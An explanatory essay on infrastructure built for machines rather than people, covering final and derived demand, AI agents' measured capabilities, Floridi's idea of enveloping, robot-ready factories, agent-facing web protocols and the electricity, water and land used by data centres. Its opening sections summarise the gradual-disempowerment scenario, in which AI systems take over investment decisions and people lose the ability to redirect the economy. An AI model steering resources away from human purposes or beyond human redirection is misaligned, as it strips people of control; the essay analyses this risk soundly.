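# When AI systems build infrastructure for machines rather than people

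## What it means to build for machines

Engineers build power plants, roads and factories to specifications that reflect somebody's needs. Road signs have letters that drivers can read at speed. A power grid supplies homes at the voltage household appliances use. A factory has lighting, breathable air, toilets and fire exits because people work in it, and it makes things that other people will buy.

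Machine-serving infrastructure is physical or digital infrastructure that is designed around machines' needs and whose output goes to machines, never reaching people even indirectly. This definition usually excludes warehouses full of robots, as well as much of the computing industry, because people eventually receive the output.

Interest in the idea comes largely from researchers who think an economy could drift in this direction without anyone deciding that it should. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a possible end state in which almost all economic activity goes into AI operations, with vast computing facilities running calculations no person can follow, towards goals that matter to no person. The title refers to the process they fear, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a coup.

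### Agents, robots and their needs

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by itself. It reads files, writes and runs code, sends messages, checks the result and tries again, while a person sets the goal and may check its progress occasionally. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves things in them. Some systems are both, but many factory robots repeat one programmed motion without an AI agent, and many agents work only with software and data.

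A machine's needs are the conditions it requires to operate. They include electricity, cooling, chips, spare parts, bandwidth (the capacity of a network to carry data) and surroundings that sensors can read, such as level floors, fixed layouts and printed markers. Needs in this sense don't imply feelings, since a processor needs cooling as a lawnmower needs petrol, and this discussion doesn't depend on whether any AI system has experiences. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean reshaping an environment so that machines of limited ability can work in it.

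Machines need less than people in some ways and more in others. A robot can do without daylight, fresh air and a canteen, but a loose cable or wet patch that a worker would step over without thinking may stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They apply the term to single AI systems and to societal systems such as an economy or a state, and it extends naturally to a firm. They note that calling an economy fairly well aligned does not imply that it satisfies everybody or is just.

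### Final and derived demand

Final demand is demand for goods that people want for their own sake, while derived demand is demand for goods needed to make other goods. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a person buying a cup of coffee, which farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all helped to produce. Hardly anybody wants a roasting plant or a container port for its own sake, so demand for those derives from the drinker's demand for coffee.

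The same paper gives two figures for the United States that show how much people are at both ends of such chains, as consumers and as workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. The paper concludes that the modern economy consists primarily of humans producing for other humans. The remaining 30% of GDP is mainly government spending and business investment, so it does not measure how much machines receive.

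Statisticians who compile national accounts count a new factory or power plant as part of final demand, because no other firm uses it up in production that year. In the stricter sense of the term, a power plant meets only derived demand, because people want electricity for what it lets them do.

### Who runs it, who can use it, whom it serves

Discussions of "building for machines" often conflate three independent questions: who designs and maintains the facility, who can physically use it, and whose purposes its output serves. Only the third determines whether a facility is machine-serving. To answer it, one follows the output from buyer to buyer until it reaches somebody who wants it for its own sake, or until it becomes clear that it never will.

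A shoe factory could run in the dark, with robots cutting and stitching while AI agents order the leather and schedule repairs. Only machines could use the building, since a person would have nowhere safe to stand. But people would still wear the shoes, so the demand for the robots' work would derive from human demand. The imaginary Hammer Co. in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* works in the same way. It replaces its whole staff with "Hammer Bots" because a competitor has done so, but it still depends on customers who want the cheapest hammer. The job losses are serious, but the factory continues to serve people.

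A data centre that answers people's questions is hard to classify. Its design already follows the needs of machines closely, with electricity and cooling deciding much of the layout, but it serves people as long as they read the answers. The same chips can also do other work without any change to the building. One row of machines may be drafting a letter for somebody while the next trains a new AI model and another runs agents that buy services from other agents. The test of whether a data centre serves people or machines therefore has to apply to the work rather than the building, and the result may be a proportion rather than a yes or no. Training a model that people will later use meets a derived demand, much as making a machine tool does. Trade between agents does too, provided that the chain of purchases ends at a person.

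A hospital might dig a service tunnel too small for a person, through which low carts carry linen, meals and blood samples. The tunnel is sized for machines, and the drawback is that no porter can crawl in to clear a jam. Access is the only thing reserved for machines. People designed the tunnel and may well maintain the carts, and the linen still goes to patients. A hospital can therefore come to depend heavily on a passage that its staff cannot enter but that still serves people.

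Solar farms would serve machines if their electricity went only to factories making solar panels for more solar farms, even if people designed the first farm and anyone could walk between the rows. Each demand for electricity would derive from another demand, and none would trace back to a person who wants something for its own sake. Because all the customers would be machines, their requirements would also determine what the farms must deliver, at what voltage and when. In this sense, machine needs would govern the design even if it included footpaths for visitors.

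Whether the farms serve "only" machines depends on what their owners do with the power and what they plan to do with it later. If the owners mean to connect the farms to a city in ten years' time, the loop is an investment, and people have always put off consumption to build capacity. If the owners sell some of the power and live on the proceeds, part of the output already reaches people. The farm is harder to classify if an owner could draw on the power but reinvests it every year, and eventually leaves the decision to an agent that goes on reinvesting. There is probably no exact date on which such a farm changes category. The three questions are logically separate, but over time the answer to one may change the answer to another. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take on more of the decisions about investment and suppliers.

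National accounts would not show the change, because they count each new solar farm as investment, and so as growth, no matter who uses the electricity. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that such an economy might look prosperous by traditional measures while its growth became disconnected from human needs.

A simple control program that turned every spare kilowatt-hour into more panels would be enough to run the solar loop. The machine needs no wishes of its own, because "purpose" here means only the result towards which the system steers. Machine-serving infrastructure is also not necessarily harmful. A small solar loop on empty desert might hurt nobody, while a landmine factory is harmful even though it serves the purposes of the people who order the mines. The harm from solar loops would depend on how much land, energy and material they took, and on whether people could still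 redirect them.

### What AI agents can do at present

Recent progress in AI most directly affects who designs and maintains infrastructure, and the best measurements of that progress come from software. A common measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed. It is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. An agent with a forty-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take people forty hours, though it may finish them much sooner than a person would.

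METR, the nonprofit behind the measure, published an update on 20 November 2026 that added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

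Figures from everyday work inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On OpenAI's own work, then, agents succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person around two hours, far less than a week. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, which explains part of the gap. Another part comes from the choice of tasks, since benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

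The length of task that agents can handle also depends on the required reliability. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Hong (2026) similarly reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested on real work at the research organisation Epoch AI met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. These in-house results are the more relevant ones for anyone considering handing a power plant to an agent, which would require a success rate far above 80%.

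AI development is currently the closest thing to machines building machines. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rates its own research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude worked with full autonomy on none of the work measured. The ratings deserve some caution because Claude made them itself.

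An outside check followed in November. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible and estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration. People remained in control of the research and used the models mostly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

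Outsiders can verify little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. They leave open how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to make a model, was not the cause, but compute is only one of the inputs. Based on both accounts, the direction seems well supported, but the size of AI's contribution does not.

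At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. These figures all concern work that an agent does through a computer. The chips that models run on also need installing, powering, cooling and replacing, and a score for writing code doesn't indicate how well an agent with a robot would do that.

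## Adapting workplaces and networks to machines

How well a robot does a physical job depends on its surroundings as well as the robot itself. Engineers call the space within which an industrial robot can work successfully its envelope. A welding arm may hit every seam inside its envelope, but it cannot weld a car door that arrives half a metre outside it.

### Enveloping

*Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) took the name "enveloping" from this engineering term and claimed that people had been reshaping the world to suit machines for decades without fully realising it. Floridi's standard example is the dishwasher. Manufacturers put a very simple machine inside a waterproof box with a door, rather than building a walking robot that washes plates at the sink as a person would. *The Fourth Revolution* adds the robotic lawnmower, whose owner must first lay a border wire around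 the grass so that the machine can find the edge. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) notes that Amazon designed whole warehouses to suit its robotic shelves.

The inside of a dishwasher is designed around the machine's needs, but the machine cleans dishes for people to use. Enveloping, or fitting an environment to a machine, therefore meets only the design part of the definition of machine-serving infrastructure.

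Floridi explains the success of such boxes by separating a task's complexity from its difficulty. Complexity is the number of steps and amount of memory a computation needs, while difficulty is the skill, especially manual skill, a task needs. Tying a shoelace takes few steps but a lot of skill, washing up for fifty people takes many steps but little skill, and ironing shirts takes many steps and a lot of skill. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so designers do best to change the surroundings to make a difficult task merely complex. In 2016 Nike did this with a shoe that tightens itself around the foot using a sensor, a motor and cables, which removed the need for a robot that can tie laces. Computer scientists have a standard measure of complexity, but Floridi concedes that he has to stipulate a scale for difficulty.

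The scheme also suggests that tightly controlled places will change soonest, such as airports, where a driverless shuttle is plausible. The school bus in Floridi's village has to deal with snow, country roads and lost satellite signals, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will envelop that route.

In 2011 Floridi argued more broadly that engineers had failed to build machines that understand anything, while the world had become increasingly suited to machines without understanding. Some of his evidence for the failure is now out of date. In *The Fourth Revolution* he quotes a prize-winning chatbot that could not say what was wrong with a nonsensical sentence about the four capitals of France, a question that current language models answer easily. His point about surroundings partly holds, because a model that understands the sentence still can't find the edge of a lawn without a wire,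 a camera or a map.

Floridi worries that people will end up adapting to machines. He compares the situation to a marriage in which one partner works hard but never bends, while the other is easygoing and grows lazier every year. The household ends up arranged around the inflexible partner, who represents the machine. He imagines people building houses with round walls and long-legged furniture to suit a robot vacuum cleaner. The example is deliberately minor, and he notes that saws and bricks already led people to build square rooms. Rebuilding a wall would also cost far more than buying a better vacuum cleaner.

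The worry is more serious where people have no alternative. Floridi's *Enveloping the World* gives the example of financial markets, where machine-readable data are sometimes the only relevant data and programs act on them in fractions of a second. Anyone who wants to trade at that speed must use a machine. People can also become components of a system, as when reCAPTCHA used them to digitise books. It asked website users to prove they were human by reading scraps of scanned text that software could not decipher, and it recorded a reading once more than one user had suggested it.

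In a symposium that Syndicate published on Floridi's later work, the philosopher Alessandro Blasimme extends enveloping to institutions. Health services would reorganise so that AI could deliver care automatically, and lawmakers would change rules so that people accepted its decisions. For him, the main ethical question is whether people are the purpose of the process or a means to it. Floridi wrote in reply to another contributor, Massimo Durante, that digital technologies exert relentless pressure to turn natural environments into artificial ones. In his reply to Blasimme, he put his hope in better design. Such design would require somebody with the authority to plan a whole town or market, but most enveloping happens one building at a time.

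### Niche construction and ecosystem engineering

Other species rebuild their surroundings too, and biologists have two overlapping theories about the consequences. *Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers* (Jones, Lawton and Shachak, 1994) introduced the term "ecosystem engineer" for an organism that changes the supply of resources to other species by changing the physical state of living or non-living material. A beaver, for example, turns living trees into a dam. The dam creates a pond, which changes the flow of water, sediment and nutrients for everything that lives nearby, sometimes for centuries.

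A tree is an ecosystem engineer because its trunk and canopy alter wind, light and humidity. Providing food isn't enough, so a leaf that feeds a caterpillar is only a direct resource. Jones and colleagues call organisms that engineer through their own bodies autogenic engineers, and those that work on outside materials, like beavers and woodpeckers, allogenic engineers. They consider humans the outstanding allogenic engineers and add that people imitate the autogenic kind when they build glasshouses.

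*Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1999) used a genetic model to study how organisms that alter local resources also alter natural selection, and so influence which traits later succeed. *An introduction to niche construction theory* recounts that the biologist Richard Lewontin had argued that organisms construct their environments as well as adapting to them. John Odling-Smee later coined the terms "niche construction" and "ecological inheritance", which means the altered surroundings that one generation leaves to the next.

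A level warehouse floor has a similar effect. The owner may pour it for one model of wheeled robot, but it will probably outlast that model and suit the next one, and a robot with legs loses its advantage there. Industrial building closely fits Jones and colleagues' description of the species with the greatest effects, which have a large impact per individual, live densely over wide areas for a long time, and produce lasting structures that control many flows of resources.

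In their terms, though, the engineers of a robot warehouse are the people who commissioned it, just as beavers are the engineers of a pond. The robots are like the ducks that settle there. Robots or agents would become the engineers only if they began to commission and build such places themselves. That would change who designs the places, but would not necessarily change who benefits from them.

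Unlike beavers, firms can compare the costs of several designs before choosing one. They can test a layout in simulation, copy a competitor's or give up the idea, and planners can refuse permission. Firms and planners can also foresee a result that nobody wants, which natural selection cannot do. But each choice is made locally and can have unintended effects elsewhere. When a firm levels its own floor, for example, it also makes wheeled robots a little cheaper for everyone else to develop.

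Biologists disagree about how much niche construction explains. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* notes that organisms' changes to their environment are not necessarily adaptive, and treats it as an open question whether niche construction is an evolutionary process at all. *Niche Markets* (Manning and Godfray, 2004) reviews a book by leading proponents who wanted to reformulate evolutionary theory around niche construction, and calls the book a work of advocacy. The comparison with robots relies only on the undisputed point that organisms change their surroundings and other organisms then live with the results.

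### Factory electrification

Factories gained little from electric motors until they changed their layouts, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*, a think-tank post that applies this history to robots. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove all the machines, which had to stand close to it, so owners used buildings of several storeys organised around the engine. They kept this layout when they first switched to electric motors, and productivity improved only slightly. The larger gains came once each machine had its own source of power and engineers could rearrange the floor to follow the order of production.

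Suppose a metal part in a hypothetical factory spends one hour under machine tools and five hours waiting or travelling between floors. A new motor that cuts the machining time by 10% saves six minutes out of six hours, or less than 2%. A new layout, which is possible only with that motor, halves the waiting and travelling time and saves two and a half hours, or about 42%.

Electric motors meant that factories no longer had to be laid out around the engine, and robots might mean that they no longer have to be laid out around people. Policy Gradients lists features that factories currently need because people work in them: conveyor belts at hand height, walkways, stairs, and visible warning lights. Under American workplace safety guidance, firms should also fence robots off, slow them down near people and cut their power for maintenance. Most of these constraints probably remain as long as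 anyone works on the floor. A firm that replaces nine workers in ten may therefore keep nearly all of its old layout. The largest change to the building may come when the last worker is replaced, though people who come in to make repairs will still need space to stand.

Policy Gradients doesn't quantify the gains from electrification or say how long they took, so the history suggests that adapting workplaces to robots could bring gains but can't be used to forecast their size or timing. It is still a reason not to judge robots solely by disappointing results in old buildings. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any unprofitable technology unless someone eventually rebuilds a site and measures the difference.

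### Humanoid and purpose-built robots

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, with two arms, hands, and legs or some other way to move about. Its great advantage is that it fits workplaces built for people, so a firm could put one at a workbench in place of a person with little rebuilding. This would make financial sense once the robot cost less than the worker or did the job well enough to justify its price. Firms already use humanoids in warehouses to move containers with the same equipment that people use. Policy Gradients explains that humanoids are also easier to train in some respects, because much of the data for robot learning comes from people who wear motion sensors or steer a robot remotely, and movements recorded from a human body transfer most easily to a similar one.

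The newsletter essay *Toward deep automation* makes the opposing case that humanoids are needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for factory work. One robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation, training and support. Simpler machines that hardly anybody calls robots already make most of the movements in a modern factory, and a humanoid would only take over the jobs left to people.

The essay supports this with a calculation about a product that takes 1,000 separate motions to make. If 1,000 general-purpose robots each perform all the motions in turn, together they finish an average of one product in the time a single motion takes. A chain of 1,000 devices, each of which makes one motion and passes the product on, finishes products at the same rate. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot, the chain produces 100 times as much per dollar. If each device also works ten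 times faster, the chain produces 1,000 times as much per dollar.

These ratios are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out breakdowns in the chain. If every device must be working for the line to move, and each one independently works 99.9% of the time, the whole line runs only about 37% of the time. In the hall of general-purpose robots, one broken robot reduces output by a thousandth. Engineers can store half-finished products between the line's stages so that one fault doesn't stop everything, but this takes space and money.

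The chain also needs uniform parts and enormous volumes. For an ordinary industrial robot, a factory must present every part in the same place and at the same angle. Policy Gradients reports that this is why installation and setup usually cost more than the robot. Sewing is hard to automate because cloth never lies the same way twice, and car makers still assemble wiring almost entirely by hand for much the same reason. Some firms chemically stiffen fabric so that a robot can handle it like sheet metal, which is enveloping applied to the material itself.

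*Toward deep automation* answers that AI will make specialised machinery cheaper to design. Programs would work out the parts of a production line, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers would make them. Its example is a Chinese firm whose chess-playing robot arm would have pushed its product's price to around $40,000. The company's Mr Tang told BBC News that AI-assisted engineering had brought the cost down to $1,000. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of ordinary redesign. The essay argues that human-like robots would still be useful for assembling one-off machines, but such work is rare compared with running the lines.

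Production volume explains much of the disagreement. A plant that makes millions of identical connectors can afford a floor designed around them, but a repair workshop that handles a different fault every hour cannot, and neither can most homes. Policy Gradients describes humanoids as transition labour, which is plausible for high-volume factories, but the description doesn't indicate how long the transition would last. It could be long, because buildings stand for decades and a single robot design that suits thousands of low-volume jobs could become cheap through mass production. Some industrial work has never suited a human shape, such as lifting two tonnes or moving silicon wafers that a person would contaminate.

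### Sites already arranged around robots

A "lights-out" factory is one that can run with hardly anyone inside. FANUC, a robot manufacturer, has highly automated plants where robots assemble robots, and Xiaomi has similar plants that make phones. Policy Gradients describes both as relying on large numbers of industrial robots with minimal human supervision. The robots repeat nearly the same motions, and people have to reprogram them when the process changes. FANUC's plants come close to machines building machines, but the firms that use its robots mostly make things for people.

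These plants show that production with almost no staff is possible, but Policy Gradients gives no output, staffing or injury figures for either company, so it is unclear how much the layout contributed. A fair test would compare a new robot-ready building with a new building designed for people, because a modern plant would probably outperform an old one whether robots or people worked in it.

Injury counts can mislead when automation shrinks a workforce. If a site goes from 100 workers and four injuries a year to 20 workers and one injury, the count falls by three-quarters, but the risk to each remaining worker rises from 4% to 5%. Both the count and the individual risk matter, because 80 people no longer face the danger and the other 20 may now do the awkward jobs that robots can't do.

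Some of the most dangerous jobs are in places that are hard to adapt to machines. Workers who clean excess metal off castings breathe silica dust, and the job stays manual because every casting comes out slightly different. Welders inside a ship's hull work in heat and fumes, in cramped spaces that conventional robots can't manage. Shipyards have begun to use AI-guided welding robots for a few narrow tasks but still rely mainly on people. Shipbuilders can't reshape the inside of a hull to suit a machine, so making this work safer through automation requires more capable robots.

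### Websites, protocols and payments for agents

The same choice between human and machine surroundings arises on the web. Most web pages are designed for people who look at a screen and use a mouse, and some include puzzles intended to keep programs out. An agent can work through these pages with simulated clicks and typing, much as a humanoid robot works in a building designed for people. It can instead use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another, such as a weather forecast, without going through a web page.

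*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, suggests that this way of working may be transitional. In the longer run, it expects operating systems and even hardware interfaces to be made for machine users. Such systems might include lasting identities for agents, explicit permissions, logs that an auditor can check, and protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) designed for machines. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, likewise propose redesigning the web for AI agents.

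*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) covers shared systems that shape how agents interact with the world and systems that detect and remedy harm that agents cause. A firm could use a protocol internally to manage its own agents, much as it uses Slack and Google Docs to help its staff work together, or many organisations could adopt one across the internet.

Payments are one area where agents might need new infrastructure. Checkout pages are designed for a cardholder who is looking at the total. When an agent buys a train ticket, the seller needs to know whom it represents and how much it may spend, and the traveller needs a record in case it books the wrong day. Permissions and logs would provide this information, making the purchase easier for machines to carry out and for people to check.

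Agents' share of web activity depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose agents make 2% of purchases in a market and load 200 pages per purchase, while people load four. For every 100 purchases, agents load 400 pages and people load 392, so agents account for about half the traffic but 2% of the sales. Agents that click through ordinary pages may also be hard to distinguish from people in a website's records. Even if agents accounted for a very high share of traffic, the network would not be serving machines as long as people received the goods.

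Rebuilding also costs far less online. People and machines have to share a warehouse's one floor, but an online shop can run a page for people and an API for agents from the same stock list. People lose out only if the shop stops maintaining the page or offers its best prices only through the API. Their resulting dependence on agents could become hard to reverse.

### Whether more capable AI needs less enveloping

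If enveloping makes up for machines' limitations, better machines should need less of it. Floridi accepts this, though he describes a trade-off that settles at some equilibrium. The evidence partly supports the objection. Agents can already operate software made for people, and robots with better vision and touch could sew unstiffened cloth. A hospital or a shop might then use machines without changing its corridors.

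A machine that doesn't need special surroundings may still work faster or more cheaply in them. People build roads even though they can walk across a ploughed field. Humans are probably the most adaptable large animals alive, and they have also rebuilt their surroundings more than any other, because the abilities that help them cope with a place also let them improve it.

A firm gains financially by rebuilding when the saving per unit, multiplied by the number of units, exceeds the cost of the work. For example, a robot-friendly layout might save €0.50 a unit and cost €1 million on a line that makes three million units over its life. The total saving is €1.5 million, so the firm rebuilds. Better robots that cope well with the old layout might reduce the saving to €0.10 a unit, or €300,000, and the firm would then leave the building alone, consistent with the objection. But if AI also cut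 the cost of designing and installing the new layout to €200,000, rebuilding would pay again. The result depends on whether the saving or the cost of rebuilding falls faster, and *Toward deep automation* predicts that design will become much cheaper.

Unreliability is another reason to adapt workplaces and networks to machines. OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Capable but unreliable machines benefit a lot from surroundings that prevent certain mistakes, even when those mistakes are rare.

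More capable AI would therefore probably reduce the enveloping that machines need in order to work. Floridi's village, for example, would more likely get a bus that can drive in snow than a road rebuilt for a less capable one. But firms would probably do more enveloping where it is optional and profitable, and the gains from rebuilding are largest in high-volume factories, warehouses and payment systems.

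## Data centres, power and chips: whose demand is being met

Few buildings suit machines as closely as data centres, which house the computers, called servers, that store files, run websites, and train and run AI models. By 2027, a rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles energy statistics and forecasts for governments. A rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Power use can also swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second, so operators are adding batteries to smooth it. A data centre's design does not show whose demand its output meets.

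### The scale of the build-out

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity use grew by 3%. Data centre use reached 485 TWh that year, about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh world total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA first projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. It raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, according to Davies (2026), *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*.

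National shares can be much higher. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites estimates that data centres used 4.5% of US electricity in 2024 and will use 9–17% by 2030. They already use over 20% of Virginia's electricity.

The world's data centres have a combined capacity of 120 gigawatts (GW), and another 120 GW could follow by 2030, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same *Outlook*. Running 120 GW continuously would take about 1,050 TWh a year, more than twice what data centres used in 2025. Owners fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first, so announced capacity is a poor guide to electricity use.

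The IEA also uses satellites to track 93 sites built specifically for AI. Together they had reached 17 GW by September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, and should reach about 50 GW when complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That would average around 540 MW per site. In September, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. At full power all year, it would use about 0.03% of the world's electricity.

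Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is roughly 0.6% of world economic output and equivalent to a little over 2% of US output, though some of the money is spent outside the US and Amazon's share also pays for warehouses. The four firms spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

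### Household electricity bills

A new data centre can raise or lower household electricity prices. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, with annual fixed costs of $600 million for wires and power plants and fuel costs of 4 cents per kWh. Its customers pay 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kWh a year. Fuel costs rise to 4.5 cents per kWh because less efficient plants have to run, but fixed costs fall from 6 cents to 5 cents per kWh, so the average price falls to 9.5 cents. If the utility also has to spend $300 million a year on new plants and lines, the average price rises to 12 cents.

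US electricity prices rose between 2015 and 2024, but data centres seem to have made the increase slightly smaller. Watten and colleagues estimate that each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4%. Simply comparing states would be misleading, because developers may build where they expect cheap power. Watten and colleagues therefore predict data-centre growth from the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, which should affect today's electricity prices only through data centres, after allowing for population and economic output.

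The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor, but a statistical test designed for weak predictors still rejects the idea that data centres raised prices. Old roads may also have influenced industry and the grid in ways that population and output don't capture. Watten works for the Electric Power Research Institute, which electric utilities largely fund. More importantly, the data end in 2024, and according to the study, supply shortages could reverse the effect.

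Local studies find that data centres have little effect on electricity rates in either direction. The energy consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in some US counties after the first data centre arrived. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) calls the evidence for large local increases "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude". It also explains that such increases would be hard to see because utilities have to apply to a state commission before they raise rates, and the commission sets household rates for the utility's whole territory. A comparison between neighbouring towns can therefore miss an increase that both are paying.

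Regional evidence since 2025 is less reassuring. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid to be available at future peaks. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year and stayed above $320 in later auctions despite price caps, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). PJM's independent market monitor estimates that capacity charges over four auctions would have been $29.4 billion, or 46%, lower without data centres, Utility Dive reports.

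Part of that demand is only forecast, so customers may be paying to reserve power for data centres that nobody builds. E3 attributes about half of the first price jump to growing demand, and the rest to rule changes, plant closures, lower capacity ratings for fossil-fuel plants and other supply problems. PJM (2026) says the auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some buyers own power plants or have long-term contracts.

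Capacity is only one part of the wholesale bill. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres accounted for that share in the first part of 2026, while total costs rose by 46% to $56.7 billion. Even if data centres had added nothing the year before, their 9% would account for less than a third of the increase. *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* (Hammer) gives the monitor's estimate as $11.11 per megawatt-hour, which would add about $10 a month to the bill of a household that uses 900 kWh a month if suppliers passed it on in full. A typical bill at one New Jersey utility rose by $26.87 a month in June 2025. The state regulator named the capacity auction as the main cause but did not isolate the data centres' share.

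Ageing equipment and extreme weather also contribute significantly to higher bills, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research reported in Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. The laboratory found that growing demand was associated with lower rates, but E3 says this link did not hold in the PJM region.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data-centre projects running, a total of 38.9 GW. Household costs were 1.64 cents per kWh higher from May to October, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission lines caused the rest. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh depending on the weather. Building only a quarter of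 the announced capacity still produced about 60% of the wholesale increase, so cancelled projects may help households less than one would expect.

The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed gas plants beside the data centres. By August 2026, developers also had plans for about 180 GW of gas capacity for data centres in the United States, according to Portfolio. But turbines are scarce, and the IEA expects only around 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030.

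New supply may eventually relieve some of the pressure. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which follows US counties from 2010 to 2024, finds that generating capacity takes about three years to respond to the first data centre because of construction time. The older national results and the recent PJM results are probably both right, because spare capacity was much easier to find before 2025. Households in a tight market can still buy as much power as they need, but they already pay more for it because data-centre owners want the same power.

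### Water, land and memory chips

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that US data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres in 2023, or about 200 litres per American for the year, which is less than a typical American uses at home in a day. The power plants that supplied them consumed roughly twelve times as much. The estimate is based on server numbers and typical cooling systems, since few sites publish meter readings, and it predates much of the AI build-out. A national average is also a poor guide to conditions in a dry town with one large site, where drought, farming and new housing may be draining the same supply.

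Land is scarce only locally. If a one-gigawatt campus covers five square kilometres, the 120 GW that could be added by 2030 would need 600 square kilometres, less than the area of Singapore. But a developer can easily outbid a farmer or housebuilder for a field beside a substation. Measuring the effect on land prices would mean separating it from the effect of demand for warehouses and homes, which often need the same well-connected sites.

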